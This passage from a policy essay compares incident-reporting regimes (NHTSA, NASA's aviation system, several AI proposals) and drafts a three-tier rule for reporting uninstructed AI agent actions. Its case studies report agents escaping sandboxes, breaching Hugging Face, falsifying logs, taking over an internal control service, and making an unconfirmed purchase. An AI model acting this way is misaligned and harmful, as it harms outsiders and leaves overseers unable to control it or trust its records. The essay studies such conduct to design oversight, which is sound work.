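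The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, chose a trigger that requires less judgment. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash. For the most serious crashes, the order used criteria that are easy to check, such as a death, a trip to the hospital, an inflated airbag or a vehicle that needed towing.

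In 2025 NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. A crash involving driver assistance no longer qualifies merely because the car was towed, and a minor crash of a self-driving car qualifies only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The change reduces paperwork about minor crashes. It also makes crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare, because a fall in reports could come from better cars or from the new rules. A legislature that expects to adjust an AI threshold could avoid this problem by having companies apply both the old and new definitions for a few months.

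NHTSA's order also shows how a reporting rule can reward companies for not knowing about incidents. Some manufacturers receive data automatically from their cars after a crash, while others learn of crashes mainly from customers or the police. NHTSA warns that the first group may therefore report more crashes even if its cars are no less safe. The order also cannot guarantee that reports are complete. In October 2023, a Cruise self-driving car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

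Mandatory reports still produce much better data than news coverage. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, and the average delay before a report was 170 days. California requires companies to report both collisions and the miles their cars drove, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to miles would be the number of runs, broken down by the tools and permissions the agents had.

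### Limited immunity in exchange for candor

NASA has collected confidential aviation reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is meant to make admitting a mistake safer than hiding it. When a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports the mistake, NASA removes the pilot's name and sends back a dated slip as proof of the report. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine a pilot who can produce the slip or suspend their license.

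This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and the FAA had not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

The FAA waives some punishments for small mistakes, most of which it would never have discovered. In return, it learns about confusing runway signs and badly designed procedures before they cause deaths. The exclusions deny protection to reckless pilots and keep serious cases in the ordinary legal system. But the reports don't measure how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose whether to file and have more reason to do so when they fear the FAA already knows.

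Several features would be hard to copy for AI. The immunity protects an individual, while the important reporter in AI is often a company with lawyers, competitors and a share price. Removing a developer's name would hardly hide its identity, because only a few companies make the most advanced models. "Inadvertent" is also harder to apply. An agent's break-in may surprise its developer, but the developer may have deliberately chosen to run the test with weak containment, and immunity for the break-in should not cover that choice.

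The system could work better for employees. An engineer who noticed that colleagues had dismissed a security alert could report it without risking their career. Aviation also has a precedent for this. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians.

### Do near misses outnumber harms by 300 to 1?

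Advocates of near-miss reporting often say that about 300 near misses occur for every serious accident. If that ratio held for AI, a low reporting threshold would produce many early warnings and a lot of paperwork.

The ratio goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. By that estimate, harmless accidents are 300 times as common as major injuries but only ten times as common as injuries of any kind. In a 2000 *BMJ* article, Barach and Small put near misses at three to 300 times as common as harmful events, a range too wide for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

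The safety consultant Fred Manuele has criticized Heinrich's work. Nobody can check the ratio because the original records are not available, and Heinrich described its basis differently in later editions of the book. Manuele also rejects the idea that reducing minor accidents will reduce major ones in proportion, which many managers inferred from the ratio. Minor and major accidents often have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. An independent panel later concluded that this was a mistake.

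For AI agents, the ratio depends on choices that have little to do with danger. A developer that runs a thousand more adversarial tests will create more near misses without causing any more harm. If a firewall blocks one agent 500 times in an hour, that could count as one near miss or 500. If only a few dozen of the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills described were harmful, the ratio would be well above 300 to 1, but a different definition could change it tenfold.

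Heinrich's ratio also assumes that minor and serious accidents are of the same kind. An agent that gets around a length limit and one that breaks into a company may both be working around an obstacle, so the first could be a warning of the second. Or they may have only a label in common. Researchers could test this by checking whether models that often break small limits in tests also cause more serious incidents later. Until someone does, the number of near misses is a poor measure of the risk of disaster, and the better reason to collect reports of them is that a single report may reveal a weakness that other developers share.

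## How could a rule combine mandatory and voluntary reporting?

Most reform proposals would make companies report the most serious events and invite reports of the rest. They differ on near misses, events in tests and who should receive the reports. A legislature could still combine parts of them into a rule with three tiers.

### The main proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public would have an easy way to report. CSET recommends all three because each has failed alone in other industries. Voluntary reporting in health care, for instance, missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

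*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a rule focused on security. Before releasing an advanced AI system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakens a claim would be a reportable incident. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then discovers someone using it to attack an electricity substation. The company would have to report this even if the attack failed.

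| Proposal | What companies must report | Who receives it | Protection or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Incidents that regulations specify | An independent outside body | A separate agency investigates significant incidents |
| Wei and Heim | Mainly severe harm, in stages | Usually a regulator, with a non-regulator for some voluntary reports | Confidentiality and limited liability for voluntary reporters |
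| Ortega | Events that weaken a claim in the security case | A government agency, within 24 hours | The agency can investigate and order changes |
| Arnold and Llerena | Events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous capabilities or show that safeguards failed | An agency that shares reports with bodies able to act on them | Confidentiality; some reports anonymized and combined |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including those in training and tests | The authorities under existing state and EU laws | Independent investigation; trial safe harbors |

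Ortega's trigger lets a company settle many hard questions before anything goes wrong, but it also gives the company a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But the broader a claim is, the harder it is to tell whether an event weakens it, and Ortega leaves open how much evidence that would take.

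Sidhu and colleagues treat the scope of the mandatory duty as an open problem and offer a reporting form that could work with any trigger. An outside body would give each incident an ID number to link its initial, follow-up and final reports. Reporters would mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. They would describe what the system did in one field and put causal explanations in a separate section. That separation would have helped with Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, where only the explanation changed. However, reporters must choose at least one type of harm, and "none" is not an option. A form for uninstructed behavior would need that option, along with fields for the agent's instructions and permissions.

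Epoch AI, whose website was probed by AI agents in October, proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI models: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterward (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). Trajectory Labs, which ran the October test, had given its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. It also disclosed that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. The consent standard is useful beyond testing companies because it offers a simple way to define an outsider as anyone who did not agree to take part in the test.

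### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals disagree most about near misses. GovAI would make reporting them mandatory. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that reporting them should be voluntary, with mandatory reports for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Sidhu and colleagues write that a year after CSET's 2024 proposal, the same researchers went further and favored mandatory reports of all incidents, whatever their severity, and of near misses.

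A voluntary channel may receive very few reports. The US railroad regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, including having NASA run it, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left. AI developers may be no more willing to take part, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details about their models. They also lack the labor unions that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programs. But a mandatory duty would depend on a definition that companies can interpret almost as broadly or narrowly as they like, as the attempts to count near misses show. A reasonable compromise is to require reports of near misses only when they are connected to an event the company must report anyway, as the EU's code of practice does, and to leave the rest voluntary.

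The proposals also differ on whether they cover testing and internal use. Ortega's covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed nearly all the confirmed cases of 2026, though Ortega notes that companies could also write security cases for internal use. GovAI's would cover training, evaluation and internal use from the start, which fits the evidence better.

Arnold and Llerena argued in July that events like the Hugging Face breach might allow a relaxed reporting deadline, so that the company could concentrate on fixing the problem. Later evidence weakens that argument, because early information from OpenAI could have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. They also suggested a simple notice at once and a thorough report after the event is over, which would provide early information while still letting the company concentrate on the fix.

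Neely thinks good voluntary reports will come first and regulation will codify them. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices, decades before US workplace law adopted such private standards. Neely says Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs were open because each was certain the other would publish. But that pressure exists only when the affected party knows what happened, and the Philadelphia police knew nothing of the false homicide tip. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A voluntary system would let companies keep deciding what to report, when and how.

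### Three ways to draft the trigger

A fixed list of acts gives companies the most certainty about what to report. An engineer can check whether an agent entered a system without its owner's permission, and two engineers will usually agree. But the list can miss new kinds of behavior, such as the visa applications.

Companies can also avoid reporting by relying on a list's exact words. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach. Some companies did not report breaches in which thieves stole the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

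A general clause covers new behavior much better. The federal guidance's definition of a control incident is one example, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains another. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control of a model, however little harm it causes. The post interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test sandbox, and objects that such breakouts will keep happening because no networked environment is truly secure.

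A general clause creates uncertainty, which helps a company that wants to stay silent. Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry, where the rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had disputed. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether an action was "significant" or whether the developer had lost control of the system.

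The third option is a list followed by a residual clause for similar acts. The Moran bill takes a cautious version of this approach and would let the Secretary of Commerce add new types of event by regulation. Companies would always know what was on the list, but it would never cover the first event of a new kind. A residual clause that applies immediately would cover that event, but it would be somewhat vague. Courts may also interpret such a clause narrowly, limiting it to acts that resemble the ones listed.

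This third option is the best of the three if the two parts carry different penalties. A company could be fined for failing to report a listed act, but under the residual clause it could be fined only if it acted in bad faith or ignored published guidance. Companies would then have less reason to report every doubtful case. The regulator should also be able to shorten the list. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports of some events will become less useful once people understand those events, which is one reason they want an agency to be able to revise the rules.

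### An illustrative rule in three tiers

The following rule is only an illustration, assembled from the proposals above. It would apply to uninstructed actions and leave prompt injections and other attacks to cybersecurity rules.

1. Urgent reports would be mandatory when an agent's action reaches outsiders or defeats oversight. Whoever runs the agent would send a short notice to a regulator and to anyone affected within 72 hours. The clock would start when an employee, contractor or monitor first identified the facts. A fuller report would follow.
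2. Periodic summaries would be mandatory for actions that break a limit but stay contained. Every three months, the company would give the number of such actions, their types and dates, and the number of runs they came from. Behavior that testers deliberately provoked would go here too, as long as it affected only the systems in the test.
3. Near misses would go to a voluntary channel run by a body with no power to punish. The regulator could not use these reports as grounds for a penalty.

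The list for the first tier would include entering a system without its owner's permission, sending a form, message or payment to an outsider, falsifying records of the agent's activity, and copying model weights out of secure storage. Four factors would then determine severity:

- **Reach:** Did the agent act on anyone who had neither set its task nor agreed to that use of their system?
- **Concealment:** Did it hide or falsify its activity, or take control of a system that its operator uses to run, limit or monitor it?
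- **Reversibility:** Can the people affected undo the action completely and at little cost?
- **Recurrence:** Has the company seen the same type of action in the past year?

The first two questions would serve as the residual clause, because a yes to either would put an unlisted action in the first tier. If the people affected could not undo the action, the deadline would fall from 72 hours to 24. If the action was a repeat, the company would report the whole series as one problem and analyze its cause. A contained action that recurred after the company thought it had fixed the problem would move up to the first tier.

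Under this rule, an agent that left its sandbox, loaded a public web page and stopped would appear only in a summary. Ortega notes a stricter rule in biology, where US laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment, even if nobody was close to falling ill. A legislature could copy that rule for AI, but this would lead to many more reports. An escaped organism can also multiply unseen, whereas a company with good logs can usually check what an agent did outside its sandbox.

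### Three cases

The table applies the rule to three events from 2025 and 2026.

| Step | Visa applications | Hugging Face breach | Egg purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed? | Yes: the task called for practice forms | Yes: nobody chose Hugging Face as a target | Yes: the user asked the agent to find eggs, not buy them |
| Reach | Yes: the State Department had not agreed to receive test forms | Yes: agents entered the company's servers | No: Instacart received an ordinary order from a customer's account |
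| Concealment | None known | Yes: agents falsified logs and took over an internal service | No: the order was visible to the user |
| Reversible? | Yes: nobody had processed them | No: agents had copied private data and code | Mostly: a refund would repay the user |
| Recurrence | Yes: one in May and 19 in August | Yes: earlier rule-breaking in May and June | Yes: OpenAI knew of occasional lapses |
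| Result | Report within 72 hours | Report within 24 hours | Entry in a periodic summary |

The visa applications show how much the rule's effect depends on when a company discovers the behavior. If Anthropic had noticed the first one in May, it would have sent a short notice about a single harmless form. With that notice on file, the regulator would have seen from the 19 applications in August that the problem had continued. If Anthropic had noticed all 20 together, it would have sent one report with all the dates. The rule would not have made Anthropic find the applications any sooner in either case.

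OpenAI would have reported the Hugging Face breach more than once, because it learned of the breach in stages. On May 26, staff saw agents reach the internet against the rules. If that was all they knew, it would have gone into the next summary. If they also knew that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials, a notice would have been due by May 29.

By July 6, OpenAI knew that someone had taken over its internal software service. If the evidence pointed to its agents, OpenAI would have had to notify the regulator by July 9, two days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The notice might not have prevented the breach. But when Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, the regulator would already have known that one company's agents had recently escaped its control. The 24-hour deadline for irreversible actions would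 have applied from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, but it would have changed little because OpenAI told the public the next day.

The egg purchase is the hardest case to classify. Under the wording above, the agent did not defeat the user's oversight, because it neither hid the order nor took control of anything, though one could argue that skipping the required confirmation was enough. Not requiring an urgent report seems right for a $31.43 purchase. If OpenAI had announced a fix and the purchases had continued, the next one would have required an urgent report. A single wire transfer of $300,000 to a stranger would also require one, because the money would reach an outsider who had no part in the task.

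### Objections to mandatory reports

A company with ten employees may struggle to write a report in three days. California's law avoids this problem by covering only developers of the largest models. The illustrative rule could require periodic summaries, which would take the most work, from those developers alone. The requirement to file urgent reports should apply more widely. Few small companies will have an agent that breaks into someone else's system, but when one does, the victim needs to know. The regulator can also make reporting easier. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend public infrastructure for this purpose, partly because they think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

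Duplicated duties are a more serious problem. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. AI developers could soon face something similar. According to Fischer and Presta, Illinois will join New York at the beginning of 2027 in setting a shorter deadline than California's. A federal rule could replace much of this, because California and New York can both accept an equivalent federal standard. CSET suggests that a single authority set minimum requirements for other agencies to adapt. Until then, the states could at least share one form. This would reduce companies' paperwork, but their lawyers would still have to check each event against several definitions.

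Reports could also help attackers. An account of how an agent got into a company's servers might teach someone else to do the same, and an agency that stores hundreds of such accounts becomes a target itself. Wei and Heim distinguish between information about security flaws, which can be risky to share, and information about safety hazards, which others need to learn from. The rule could follow that distinction by having the first notice state what the agent did, when and to whom, but not the technical method. The company would supply the method through a secure channel once someone had fixed the flaw. Arnold and Llerena add that the government should be able to warn other companies with the same weakness, so it would have to share some details with them, and some risk would remain.

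Companies worry most about lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. They also warn that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave less to report and investigate. GovAI's recommendations address both problems by combining trial safe harbors with a list of the data that developers must preserve. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds a financial incentive to a voluntary version. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

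A safe harbor should protect the report but not the conduct it describes. If an agent entered another organization's system, that organization would receive its own notice under the illustrative rule, so it could investigate and sue on its own evidence. A company that reported late on purpose or left out the worst part should lose the protection.

The hardest objection concerns people the current laws don't cover. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose danger also depends on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. No developer would see such a worm in its logs, and a law that binds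 only the largest developers would place no duty on the person who released it.

The illustrative rule partly answers this by placing the duty on whoever runs the agent, including testing companies such as Trajectory Labs and businesses that use open models. Matias and Zhang likewise want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain. But criminals will not report themselves, and few private individuals would either. For those cases, the regulator would depend on the people affected, who would need a public reporting channel, like the one CSET proposes, and a way to find out whose agent it was. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents, which would have helped the German wiki's moderator find this out. A person running an open model in private could still remove whatever identified the agent.
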